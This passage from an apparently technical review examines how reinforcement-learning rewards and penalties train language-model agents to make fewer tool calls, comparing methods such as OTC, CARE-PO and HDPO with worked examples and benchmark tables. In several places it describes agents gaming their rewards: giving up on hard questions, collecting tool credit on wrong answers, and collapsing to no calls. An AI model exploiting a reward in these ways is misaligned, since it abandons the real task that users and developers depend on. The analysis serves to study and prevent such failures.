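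The number of searches that count as redundant also depends on how small a gain is worth counting. Wu and colleagues sorted the answers GPT-OSS-120B gave when it was required to search into low, middle and high bands of accuracy. Searching left 58 percent of answers in the same band, which they take as a sign that calls are often redundant. It also moved 32 percent of high-band answers to a lower band. However, the middle band runs from 0.1 to 0.9, so an answer that improved from 0.2 to 0.8 counts as unchanged. On the finer scale in the table, searching helped with 61 percent of questions, while only 31 percent moved up a band.

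The scores with perfect choices are also somewhat too optimistic as a target, because they come from picking the better of two answers after seeing both, and so include luck. If a model gets a fact right 60 percent of the time alone and 95 percent of the time with search, this method would give 98 percent, although no rule applied in advance could beat 95. GPT-5.5 ran with random sampling, so luck may explain part of its apparent nine-point loss.

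The distinction between need and utility matters most when a model uses a tool badly. When the Llama model could freely choose whether to use a calculator on word problems with large numbers, it used one on 97 percent of them and got 2 percent right. When the researchers allowed the calculator on only 20 percent of the problems, it got 14 percent right. The model needed help with most of these problems, but the calculator made its answers worse. Those calls would count as necessary under a definition based on repeated failure, but not under one based on expected gain.

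### Reading the need for a tool from hidden states

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models have the information to make better choices. They built When2Tool, a benchmark of 18 simulated environments that test calculation, factual knowledge and the ability to follow a procedure. Each environment has three difficulty levels. An easy arithmetic task might be 20 + 20, while a hard one involves numbers in the trillions. The hard factual questions are about invented entities, so no model can know the answers.

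By default, the six models tested made about one to two calls per task. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, made 864, but many of those may have been necessary, since it solved only 37 percent of the benchmark's easy tasks without tools. Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" changed little. Telling them that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly reduced calls by 0.46 per task, but accuracy fell by 8.4 percentage points overall and by 11.1 points on hard tasks.

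The researchers then looked at the models' hidden states, the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads a prompt. They had each model attempt 900 training tasks without tools and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict this label from the hidden states at the end of the prompt, and tested it on 2,250 other tasks.

The probe reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the model. Here, AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen task that needs a tool than to a randomly chosen task that doesn't. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

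The software uses the probe's prediction to write the first sentence of the model's response. If the probe predicts that no tool is needed, the response begins "I can solve this directly without using a tool". Otherwise, it begins with a statement that a tool is needed. The model continues from there and can still do the opposite. This method cut tool calls by 38 percent on average and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, without retraining the model. The instruction to use tools sparingly reduced calls by about the same amount but lowered accuracy five times as much. The probe method's effect on accuracy varied widely between models, with a fall from 79.5 to 69.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and a rise from 83.1 to 88.3 percent for Llama-3.3-70B.

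### Ignorance or habit?

A model might overuse tools because it can't tell what it already knows, or because it can tell but calls them by default anyway. In the second case, a penalty could teach the model to skip only the unnecessary calls. In the first, the model can't identify which calls are unnecessary, so it can reduce them only by giving up useful calls too.

Sun and colleagues favor habit as the explanation, because the probe finds information in the hidden states that the model's behavior doesn't reflect. But the probe might be detecting features of the question, such as long numbers, rather than the model's knowledge of its own limits. A second probe, trained only to tell easy tasks from hard ones, did somewhat worse in one comparison at a similar number of calls (82.2 percent accuracy against 84.8). The researchers accept that this doesn't rule out surface cues. On six existing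 sets of factual questions, the original probe reached an AUROC of only 0.67 to 0.80.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar gap using their own definition. The models' decisions to call a tool disagreed with their measured need on 26.5 to 54.0 percent of arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8 percent of factual questions. In the two models they traced, most errors occurred when a probe of the model's hidden states correctly identified whether a tool was needed, but the model did the opposite. Forcing Qwen3-8B to follow the probe reduced mismatches from 41.6 to 9.4 percent on arithmetic, but only from 30.5 to 19.9 percent on factual questions, where the signal in the hidden states was weaker. A long sum looks difficult, but a question about an obscure fact can look much like one about a famous fact.

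The errors included missed calls as well as unnecessary ones. Qwen3-8B made unnecessary calls on 38.2 percent of the arithmetic problems and missed necessary ones on 3.5 percent. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 15.0 and 39.0 percent, so a general tendency to call tools can't explain both models' errors.

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that a model can call tools by default. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B coding requests with a tool available and varied the wording. The probability of a tool call was 0.85 for a neutral request but 0.004 for a request to "discuss" or "explore" the code. Most of the default came from the part of the prompt that shows the model how to format a tool call. With only that part present, the probability was close to 1 for both kinds of request, and without it the model almost never called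 a tool. The experiment shows that a model can start with a strong tendency to call tools and that a single verb can suppress it, but it didn't measure whether the model needed the tool.

Zeng and colleagues argue that models make unnecessary tool calls because they underestimate their own knowledge. They estimated how well models knew the answers to mathematics problems by having them try each one 1,024 times without tools. The number of tool calls did not fall consistently as this success rate rose, and Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per problem even on those it got right more than 90 percent of the time without tools. But a model that called tools out of habit would show the same pattern, so this result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

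Their training experiments fit a learned habit better. When a 7-billion-parameter model was rewarded only for correct answers, its average number of rounds of tool calls on competition mathematics rose from 2.2 to 6.8. Accuracy also rose a great deal, so some of the extra calls probably helped. But the final average exceeded even a generous upper limit, which was the average of the largest number of calls the model had needed for a correct answer before this training.

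Habit therefore better explains overuse on arithmetic and similar tasks, while on factual questions models seem partly unable to predict which ones they can answer without a tool. It may also be hard to train a model to use the information in its hidden states. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 6,000 examples showing when to call a tool and when to answer directly, and its calls rose from 0.94 to 1.00 per task. They note that other training methods might work better.

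### Does checking an answer count as necessary?

In the perfume example, the agent's third search checked an answer it had already found. Whether that search was necessary depends on what the agent could have done with the information it had before making it, so each definition has to start from that point.

The gold chain includes a check only if its author thought to add one. Under the smallest count, a check is unnecessary if one rollout has succeeded without it. A judge asked about a competent model would probably reject the check too, since the answer was already on the page. The test for consistent success is more favorable to checking. It counts the check as necessary unless the agent would always answer correctly if it stopped after the second search.

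The expected gain depends on how often the agent is wrong and what the check does. Suppose the agent's answer is right 95 percent of the time, and a check corrects 80 percent of wrong answers but spoils 1 percent of right ones. The check then raises accuracy by

0.05 × 0.80 − 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.03

If a call is as bad as losing 0.1 correct answers, as in Srinivasan's simulation, the check isn't worth making. But if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, correcting a wrong answer is worth 11 right answers. The same check is then worth 0.34, which is more than the 0.1 lost by making the call. An outcome reward of 1 or 0 leaves out this extra harm, so an agent trained on it has no reason to check more carefully when mistakes do more harm.

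*Before Agents Decide* (2026) argues that agents should judge whether their evidence is good enough before they answer or act, and gather more if it isn't. One of its examples from human practice is repeating a measurement under slightly different conditions. A rule against repeated tool calls could penalize an agent for doing the same.

Some checks matter even when the action would have succeeded without them. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes an agent that refunds one charge after looking up another for the same amount. The refund may be allowed and go through, but nothing the agent looked up showed that the refunded charge was a duplicate or eligible for a refund. By that paper's standard, the agent should have looked up the right charge first. If the necessary number of calls is the fewest used in any successful attempt, that lookup was unnecessary, and an agent that skipped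 both lookups and guessed correctly would set the target for later attempts.

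## How do penalties on the number of calls work?

The simplest minimality penalty is the same for every call. Other designs penalize only calls beyond a budget, which may come from a reference solution or from the agent's own successful attempts.

### A flat charge per call

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and each call costs c. If the agent would answer correctly with probability p now and with probability q after one more call, that call changes the expected reward by

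q − p − c

The call therefore increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than the penalty c. With a penalty of 0.05, a search that raises the chance from 60 to 95 percent is worth making, but a check that raises it from 95 to 98 percent is not. This is the expected-gain definition of necessity, with a threshold that the designer sets.

Srinivasan's simulated agents behaved as this rule predicts. Each insurance call added less than 0.04 correct answers, so the agent penalized 0.05 per call stopped making them.

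Some calls are worth making only together. In the perfume example, identifying the singer barely helps until another search finds the birthplace. With a penalty of 0.05 per call, the two searches lower the reward by 0.10, so they are worth making if together they raise the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. The agent can learn to make both searches because training scores whole rollouts, but only if it sometimes makes both during training.

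A flat penalty per call can discourage an agent from attempting hard questions. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a question takes ten searches for a 40 percent chance of success, a penalty of 0.05 per search subtracts 0.50 from an expected reward of 0.40, so the agent does better by giving up at once. A penalty of 0.01 would make those searches worthwhile but would do less to discourage unnecessary searches on easy questions.

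A flat penalty per call also only roughly reflects how much processing a call adds, because the model has to process each result again at every later step. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to make 59 percent fewer calls, and the amount of text it processed fell by 67 percent. An early call with a long result adds more processing than a late one, but both receive the same penalty.

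### Why a charge changes the best policy

Some additions to a reward cannot change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this for potential-based shaping, the safe kind of shaping that the boat-race designers did not use. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every situation s. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

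γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, at most 1, is the factor by which later rewards are discounted.

When these extras are added up over an attempt, the potentials in between cancel. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that only γᵀΦ(final situation) − Φ(starting situation) remains after T steps. The starting situation doesn't depend on the policy. In tasks that end, the potential must be zero at the end for the guarantee to hold, according to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The extras then add up to the same total for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

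Suppose a search agent's rewards are not discounted, and the potential is the agent's estimated chance of answering correctly from the documents it has found. The potential is 0.2 at the start, rises to 0.6 after a useful search, and drops to 0 once the agent answers.

| Rollout | Extra reward at each step | Total from shaping | Total from a flat charge of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
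| Searches once, then answers | +0.4, −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.05 |
| Makes the same search three times, then answers | +0.4, 0, 0, −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.15 |

The shaping reward gives the agent early feedback that the search was useful, but no reason to avoid repeating the search. The flat penalty for each call discourages repetition because the total penalty increases with the number of calls.

The penalty can reduce the number of calls only because it is never reversed. If a designer wrote it as a potential, with Φ set to −0.05 times the number of calls so far, each call would lower the reward by 0.05. But the potential would have to return to zero when the agent answers, which would add back everything the penalty had subtracted.

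The guarantee applies only to the total reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward, although no policy can raise its total by looping.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task. A penalty on each call leaves the best policy unchanged if every call raises the chance of success by more than the penalty. Otherwise, it removes calls that help a little as well as calls that don't help at all. A smaller penalty removes fewer helpful calls. Under GRPO, though, even a tiny penalty can dominate the training signal when every answer in a group is correct, just as a tiny bonus can.

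### A budget with slack

One way to avoid punishing long tasks is to let the agent make some calls for free. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, trained agents on 20 services that they built for the purpose, such as a bank and a calendar, whose data change as the agent acts. Much of the reward depended on the share of reference steps that the agent completed. This is a form of recall, so on its own it encourages extra calls. To counter that, they set a budget B for each task and penalized only the calls beyond it:

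B = g + ⌈βg⌉

penalty = α × max(0, m − B) ÷ B

Here g is the number of calls in the gold chain, m is the number the agent made, and the brackets round up to a whole number. Both α and β were 0.5. A task with four gold calls has a budget of 4 + 2 = 6, so the agent can make two extra calls without penalty. The penalty is 0.5 × 1/6 = 0.083 for seven calls and 0.5 for twelve.

The slack allows for exploration, since an agent on a complex task may have good reason to gather information with calls that the gold chain doesn't contain. The slack grows with the length of the gold chain, from one extra call for a chain of two calls to five extra calls for a chain of ten. The rule that Paprunia and colleagues used has no slack, so an agent that makes six calls on a four-call task loses a third of its credit for tool names and arguments.

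The budget limits guessing but doesn't eliminate it. The penalty has a weight of only 0.15 in the total reward, so a seventh call on the four-call task lowers the reward by 0.0125, while completing one more of the four reference steps raises it by 0.125. Ignoring the smaller terms in the reward, a call within the budget raises the expected reward if it has any chance of completing a missing step, and a seventh call does so if that chance is above 10 percent.

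Abdelaziz and colleagues tested the slack by retraining a 4-billion-parameter model twice, once with β set to zero and once with no penalty. BFCL Multi-Turn tests function calls over several turns of conversation, τ²-bench simulates customer service, and T-Eval tests individual skills such as planning.

| Reward | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty with slack | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
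| Penalty without slack | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
| No penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |

On two of the three benchmarks, a penalty without slack was worse than no penalty. But the result on BFCL may be largely due to chance. When the researchers regenerated the training data with a different model and kept everything else the same, the BFCL score fell from 29.0 to 22.6, almost as much as it fell without slack. Regenerating the data changed the τ²-bench score by only 0.4 points, so the 3.1-point loss without slack on that benchmark is better evidence that slack helps.

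### OTC and the fewest calls that worked

Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization (OTC) needs only a way to check answers, whereas a budget based on a gold chain requires a reference solution for every task. In *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) assume that every question has an optimal number of calls for a given model, which is the smallest number with which that model can answer correctly.

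The GRPO version estimates this number as n, the fewest calls in any correct rollout of the group. The software stores n for each question and lowers it if the agent succeeds with fewer calls later in training. One correct answer without a tool, even a lucky guess, sets n to zero.

The software then compares the number of calls in each rollout, m, with n and multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor. After simplification, the factor is

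cos(πm ÷ (2m + c)) if n = 0

sin(πm ÷ (m + n)) if n is 1 or more

The constant c controls how fast the cosine falls. Wang and colleagues set it to the maximum number of calls allowed, which was 4 for search and 3 for code.

| Calls made | Cosine, n = 0 and c = 4 | Sine, n = 1 | Sine, n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.87 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.87 |

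(The dashes mark cases that cannot occur, because a correct rollout with fewer than n calls would lower n.)

The sine depends only on the ratio of calls made (m) to calls needed (n). Making twice as many calls as needed therefore always reduces the reward by 13 percent, whether the surplus is one call or four. A single surplus call reduces the reward less on questions that need more calls, from 13 percent when n is 1 to only 1.5 percent when n is 4.

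In the earlier example of four rollouts, A answered correctly with one call and B with six, and both had an advantage of +1. With the factor applied and n equal to 1, A still earns a reward of 1, but B earns only 0.43. Their advantages become +1.56 and +0.18, and the two wrong rollouts each have an advantage of −0.87. Training still reinforces B's surplus calls, but much less than before. If the other two rollouts had also been correct with one call, B's advantage would have been negative.

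PPO usually has only one rollout per question in each update, so it has no group from which to find n. The PPO version of OTC applies the cosine to every question, and even one necessary search reduces the reward by 13 percent.

### What OTC saved and what it cost

Wang and colleagues compared agents trained with OTC to agents rewarded only for correct answers. The search agents answered factual questions from Natural Questions and questions from HotpotQA that require combining several facts. The code agents solved problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each arrow in the table goes from the result without OTC to the result with it.

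| Test | Model size and algorithm | Calls per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 7B, PPO | 3.28 → 1.04 | 44.9% → 44.6% |
| Natural Questions | 7B, GRPO | 1.70 → 0.99 | 39.9% → 44.4% |
| Natural Questions | 3B, PPO | 1.74 → 1.01 | 40.3% → 35.5% |
| Natural Questions | 3B, GRPO | 1.43 → 1.01 | 40.4% → 44.4% |
| HotpotQA | 7B, PPO | 3.74 → 1.46 | 38.0% → 38.3% |
| HotpotQA | 3B, PPO | 1.72 → 1.03 | 27.9% → 26.0% |
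| AIME 2024 | 7B, GRPO | 2.1 → 0.7 | 36.7% → 36.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 7B, GRPO | 2.1 → 0.8 | 26.7% → 23.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 1.5B, GRPO | 2.2 → 1.1 | 23.3% → 20.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 1.5B, GRPO | 2.3 → 1.1 | 23.3% → 20.0% |

On Natural Questions, the 7B model trained with PPO lost about 0.13 points of accuracy for each call it saved, a trade almost any designer would accept. The 3B model lost 6.6 points per call saved. By the break-even rule, that is worthwhile only if a call is at least as bad as losing 0.066 correct answers. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a drop of 3.3 points, which looks large, is one problem.

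The 3B model trained with GRPO also averaged 1.01 calls and reached 44.4 percent, so searching less doesn't by itself explain the same model's lower score under PPO. A 3B model that always receives the results of one automatic search gets 34.8 percent, so the PPO run had learned little beyond searching once. On five other sets of questions, the 3B agent trained with PPO did worse than its baseline on four and matched it on the fifth, while the 7B agent trained with PPO beat its baseline on all five.

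The prompt may explain part of the fall in searches, since OTC's search prompt tells the model to make every search count, while the original Search-R1 prompt explicitly allows unlimited searches. It doesn't explain the fall in calls on AIME, where the prompt didn't change. OTC's accuracy gains with GRPO may partly reflect steadier training, since the baseline runs tended to collapse early and OTC delayed the collapse.

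The results also vary widely for reasons unrelated to the penalty. In another test, Wang and colleagues doubled the whole reward. This doesn't change which policy earns the most, but the 7B model's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 44.6 to 35.4 percent. Doubling the reward mainly changes the size of the training signal, both overall and relative to the term that keeps the model close to the reference model. Because the method is so sensitive to tuning, a difference of four or five points is weak evidence unless each setting is run several times.

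### Later versions

Newer methods mostly keep OTC's idea of a smallest successful count but change how they use it. *LightSearcher* (2025) records the count over past attempts at a question and makes the reward for tool use decay exponentially above it. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, also use an exponential, but weaken it on questions that the agent often gets wrong. Their factor is

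d + (1 − d) × e^−(m − n)

where d is the share of rollouts in the group that failed. If all 16 rollouts in a group are correct, one surplus call reduces the reward to 0.37. If only two are correct, it reduces the reward to 0.92. The aim is to avoid discouraging tools on a question that the agent has barely begun to solve. In each group, the software also bars at least two rollouts from using tools, which tests directly whether the model can do without them.

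With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 2.08 calls per search question, compared with 2.87 with ordinary GRPO, and its average F1 score rose from 46.8 to 51.6. On mathematics, calls per question hardly changed, from 0.96 to 0.99. This is disappointing because the method's motivating example is a model that runs Python to add 1 and 1, although the tests contained few questions that easy. Chen and colleagues argue that OTC's penalty can suppress useful calls, but they didn't include OTC in their experiments.

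Ye and colleagues did include it in the closest thing to a replication. They reimplemented OTC on newer models and tested it on GAIA, a set of questions that can require web searches, code and file reading, with at most 20 tool calls per question. They also tested their own method, CARE-PO, which uses an instruction in the prompt to set effort to low or high.

| Model size | Untrained | OTC | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
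|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5%, 8.27 calls | 28.1%, 4.14 calls | 31.9%, 5.01 calls | 31.9%, 7.60 calls |
| 9B | 40.2%, 8.26 calls | 40.6%, 5.01 calls | 39.8%, 3.42 calls | 43.8%, 4.44 calls |
| 27B | 51.3%, 10.66 calls | 52.1%, 5.57 calls | 57.4%, 5.20 calls | 54.7%, 6.12 calls |

On GAIA, OTC again removed 39 to 50 percent of the calls without lowering accuracy. But this comparison is with untrained models, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the same training would have added without a penalty. Stating a budget in the prompt worked much worse. For the 9B model, it lowered accuracy to 35.4 percent and slightly increased the number of calls. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where most questions need two facts, OTC cut the 4B model's calls from 3.09 to 1.51 but also lowered its accuracy from 66.0 to 52.0 percent.

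The 27B figures for OTC come from a version saved partway through training. After 300 steps, the agent's calls fell to 0.01 per rollout, and in a longer run its success rate in training fell as well. Ye and colleagues describe two ways this collapse can happen. The reward may give an agent credit for saving calls even when it has gathered no evidence. And once every rollout in a group makes the same number of calls, the penalty no longer distinguishes between them. Separately, they criticize OTC for taking its target, n, from the agent's own attempts. When the agent makes fewer calls, n can fall too, which makes the penalty stricter.

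In CARE-PO, the target stays fixed. Before training, an AI judge reduces a successful attempt at each task to its essential steps, and the number of steps becomes the budget B. The judge also lists the evidence that the task requires. The cost of a rollout is

u = (calls + repeated calls) ÷ B + share of the evidence not found

and a correct answer earns 1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ(1 − u)). The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1, which keeps the reward between 0.5 and 1.5, and γ sets how steeply the reward changes near the budget.

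Suppose the budget is four calls and γ is 1. An agent that finds all the evidence earns 1.23 with two calls, 1.00 with four and 0.62 with eight. An agent that guesses correctly without any calls finds none of the evidence and earns 1.00, the same as an agent that finds all of it with four calls. Under OTC, a correct guess without calls earns the maximum.

Repeated calls count twice because they seem to do more harm. In an analysis of 221 attempts at GAIA questions by untrained models, an AI judge found that 68 percent of all calls could be removed or merged with others. Attempts that included repeated calls gave a wrong answer 68.1 percent of the time, compared with 42.2 percent for attempts that included calls with no new information. Many repeats came in loops that ran until the agent reached the limit on calls. The repeats may not have caused the errors, since an agent that is already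 stuck may well repeat itself.

CARE-PO didn't collapse at any model size, and in the last part of training fewer than 3 percent of rollouts made no calls. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for missing evidence and to a recorded successful attempt that they add to every group, but their experiments don't separate the effects of these two measures from the effect of the fixed budget. CARE-PO still removed some useful calls. At low effort, 21 percent of the calls that the 9B model no longer made were necessary, according to the judge. The 9B model also lost accuracy at both effort levels on four sets of questions that mostly require two facts.

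### Measuring the trade-off

Wang and colleagues combined calls and accuracy into one measure, tool productivity, which is the number of correct answers divided by the total number of calls. By this measure, the 7B model trained with PPO improved by 215 percent on Natural Questions. The 3B model improved by 51 percent, even though it answered fewer questions correctly.

Productivity, the ratio of correct answers to calls, grows without limit as the number of calls approaches zero. Suppose an agent can answer 50 easy questions without tools, and has an 80 percent chance of answering each of 50 hard ones after two calls. If it tries them all, it gets 90 right on average with 100 calls, a productivity of 0.9. If it makes a single useless call and gives up on every hard question, it gets 50 right and its productivity is 50.

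Another call raises productivity only if it adds more correct answers than the current average per call. Once productivity exceeds 1, no call can do that, because one call can add at most one correct answer. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, OTC's 7B model trained with GRPO answered 59.7 percent correctly with an average of 0.43 calls per question, a productivity of 1.39. Even a search certain to correct a wrong answer would have lowered that figure. Wang and colleagues trained the agents on the cosine and sine factors, not on this ratio, so the flaw affects how they compare agents but not what the agents learned.

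Ye and colleagues use a different summary:

accuracy × (1 − average calls ÷ maximum calls)

With a maximum of 20 calls, the agent that tries all the questions scores 0.855 and the one that gives up scores 0.50. This ranking is more sensible, but the formula still implicitly weighs calls against accuracy. For the 9B model at low effort, one saved call counts as much as about 2.4 points of accuracy, and this weight would change if the maximum did. Subtracting a stated penalty for each call from accuracy would make the weight explicit.

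All these measures count every call equally. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark of how efficiently agents complete tasks, compared a score based on excess calls and turns with people's choices between pairs of attempts. When the attempts differed in their number of turns, the score predicted the choice 90.6 percent of the time. When they differed only in their number of tool calls, people chose the one with fewer calls half the time. Some of the extra calls were avoidable, while others checked that a plan was feasible or kept it within the user's constraints.

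## How should the penalty be combined with the reward for a correct answer?

A developer who wants correct answers and few tool calls has to combine two measurements into one training signal. Some researchers subtract a penalty from the reward for a correct answer, and others multiply that reward by a factor that shrinks as the agent makes more calls. A third method, gating, applies the penalty only if the answer is right. A fourth uses GRPO to compute a separate advantage for each reward, then combines the advantages.

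The table shows all four methods applied to the same rollouts. A correct answer is worth 1. Adding and gating use a penalty of 0.2 per call, and the other two use 1 ÷ (calls + 1).

| Rollout | Adding | Multiplying | Gating | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 1 call | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1 for accuracy, 0.50 for efficiency |
| Right, 6 calls | −0.20 | 0.14 | −0.20 | 1 for accuracy, 0.14 for efficiency |
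| Wrong, no calls | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 for accuracy, no efficiency score |
| Wrong, 6 calls | −1.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 for accuracy, no efficiency score |

### Adding

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and each tool call subtracts 0.2. A correct answer with six calls then scores -0.2, which is less than a wrong answer with no calls. Gating, which applies the penalty only to correct answers, doesn't fix this because the correct answer still scores -0.2. Keeping the total penalty below 1 does fix it. If the software allows at most 20 calls, any penalty below 0.05 per call keeps every correct answer's score above every wrong one's.

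*Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?* (2026), which trains a model to select tools for questions about genomics, sets such a limit. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1, and the share of the available tools that the model selects can raise or lower this reward by at most 0.1. A right answer therefore earns 0.9 if the model selects every tool, and a wrong answer earns −0.9 if it selects none.

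An agent may do better by giving up on a hard question even when every right answer ranks above every wrong one. This may explain a footnote in the OTC paper, where Wang and colleagues report that when they added the tool reward to the correctness reward, the model earned more by making fewer calls without getting the answer right. If they weighted the two terms equally, the ranking of single rollouts did not cause this, because OTC's tool reward lies between 0 and 1, so every right answer would have earned at least 1 and every wrong one at most 1.

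But suppose an agent has a 40 percent chance of answering a question correctly if it makes four searches, and no chance without them. The cosine factor gives a tool reward of 0.50 for four calls and 1 for none.

| | Four searches | Answering at once |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Multiplying | 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 | 0 × 1 = 0 |

When the penalty is added to the reward for a correct answer, the agent scores higher by giving up. The genomics reward has a milder form of the same weakness. Selecting no tools instead of all of them adds 0.2 to the reward, which outweighs any loss of accuracy smaller than 10 percentage points.

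Experiments on response length suggest the same conclusion. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, compared adding a length term to the reward with multiplying the reward by a length term. When they added the term, responses quickly got shorter and the task reward fell at every weight they tried, but when they multiplied, the task reward kept rising.

### Multiplying and gating

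Multiplying also changes which calls are worth making. With a fixed penalty of 0.05, a call must raise the chance of success by at least five percentage points to be worthwhile, whatever that chance was before. With OTC's cosine factor, the first call reduces the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 0.87, so it must multiply the chance of success by at least 1.15. An agent with a 10 percent chance needs only about 12 percent after the call, while an agent with an 80 percent chance needs more than 92 percent. An agent that is already right 90 percent of the time can't gain from a call, even one that guarantees a correct answer. Multiplying therefore allows searches on hard questions but can discourage useful checks on easy ones.

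Wang and colleagues argue that multiplying the reward for a correct answer by the penalty preserves accuracy. They cite a proof about response length from Arora and Zanette's *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025). The proof assumes that training can set the probability of every possible response freely, and that each question has at least one correct response. The best policy then always answers correctly, and the penalty only affects which correct response it gives. These assumptions are too strong for tool calls. Under them, a model could in principle write any correct answer without a tool, so the best policy would never call one. The proof is therefore of little use for predicting how the penalty affects an agent that has to search because it doesn't know the answer.

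The protection against rewarding wrong answers also depends on what the factor multiplies. If the reward includes credit for correct format, a wrong but well-formed answer still gets a higher reward with fewer calls. Wang and colleagues consider this acceptable, since saving calls on a wrong answer at least saves money. But it can have a large effect on training under GRPO. Suppose correct format is worth 0.1, an earlier lucky guess has set OTC's target to zero calls, and all four rollouts of a question are now wrong. Three make no calls and get 0.10, and one makes four calls and gets 0.05. Their advantages are +0.58 and −1.73, so training strongly discourages searching on a question that the agent can't yet answer.

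When answers are graded only as right or wrong, multiplying the reward by 1 minus a penalty can be equivalent to gating the penalty. Both give 1 minus the penalty for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They differ when answers can earn partial credit, because gating needs a threshold above which the penalty applies. If only full credit triggers the penalty, an answer just short of full credit receives none. If any credit triggers it, a barely correct answer receives the full penalty. Li and colleagues prefer multiplying because the effect of the length term then grows smoothly with the task reward.

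Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a 7-billion-parameter AI judge that can search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature before choosing the better of two long answers. The judge earns 1 for the right choice and, only if the choice is right, up to 0.5 more for selecting suitable tools. When the researchers removed this gate on the tool reward, the judge searched too much in both training and evaluation. They suggest that it was collecting credit for tool selection even when its choice was wrong.

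Rewarding only the final choice had the opposite effect. The judge avoided tools, wrote shorter responses and became noticeably less accurate. Guessing between two answers is right half the time, so direct answers may have seemed good enough early in training. Raising the weight of the gated tool term from 0.5 to 1 made no statistically significant difference.

This tool term rewards good tool selection rather than few calls, so the experiment doesn't test a minimality penalty. But the result fits the remark about OTC: an ungated reward for using tools led to too many calls, and an ungated reward for saving calls led to too few. The gate may not have been the only change, though, because the ungated reward ran from −0.5 to 1.5, which suggests that it also penalized poor tool selection.

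Gating and multiplying can still discourage right answers, because GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with six responses to a question, three of them right. Without a length penalty, each right response has an advantage of +1. With the penalty, the right responses get rewards of 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20, while the wrong ones still get 0. The longest right response's reward of 0.20 is just below the group's average, so its advantage is −0.17 and training would make it less likely.

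### HDPO's separate rewards

Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, keep the two rewards separate. They used their method, Hierarchical Decoupled Policy Optimization (HDPO), to train Metis, an 8-billion-parameter agent that answers questions about images. Metis can run Python code, search the web for text and search with an image.

Their case against adding starts from a combined reward:

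combined reward = accuracy reward + α × tool reward

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of this sum, whose variance is

σ²(accuracy) + α² × σ²(tool) + 2α × covariance

The strength of each part of the signal therefore depends on how much the other part varies and on how the two vary together, which differs between questions. If α is large, the agent may skip calls that it needs. If α is small, the standard deviation is almost entirely that of the accuracy reward, and the combined advantage becomes

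(accuracy reward − mean) ÷ σ(accuracy) + a term proportional to α

Yan and colleagues conclude that as α shrinks, the pressure to save calls disappears, so no value of α works well.

HDPO instead calculates separate advantages for accuracy and efficiency. The accuracy reward is 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for correct format, and GRPO compares it across the whole group as usual. The efficiency reward is 1 ÷ (tool calls + 1) for a correct answer, and HDPO compares it only with the efficiency rewards of other correct answers. Wrong answers get an efficiency advantage of 0.

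In this example, a group has three right answers, after 0, 1 and 4 tool calls, and one wrong answer, all in the correct format. The efficiency rewards of the right answers are 1, 0.5 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.33. The last column is the sum of the two advantages, with the efficiency advantage multiplied by 0.15, the weight Yan and colleagues chose.

| Rollout | Accuracy advantage | Efficiency advantage | Combined |
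|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 0 calls | +0.58 | +1.31 | +0.77 |
| Right, 1 call | +0.58 | −0.20 | +0.55 |
| Right, 4 calls | +0.58 | −1.11 | +0.41 |
| Wrong | −1.73 | 0 | −1.73 |

(HDPO actually adds two training losses, which has the same effect unless an update reaches the cap on its size.)

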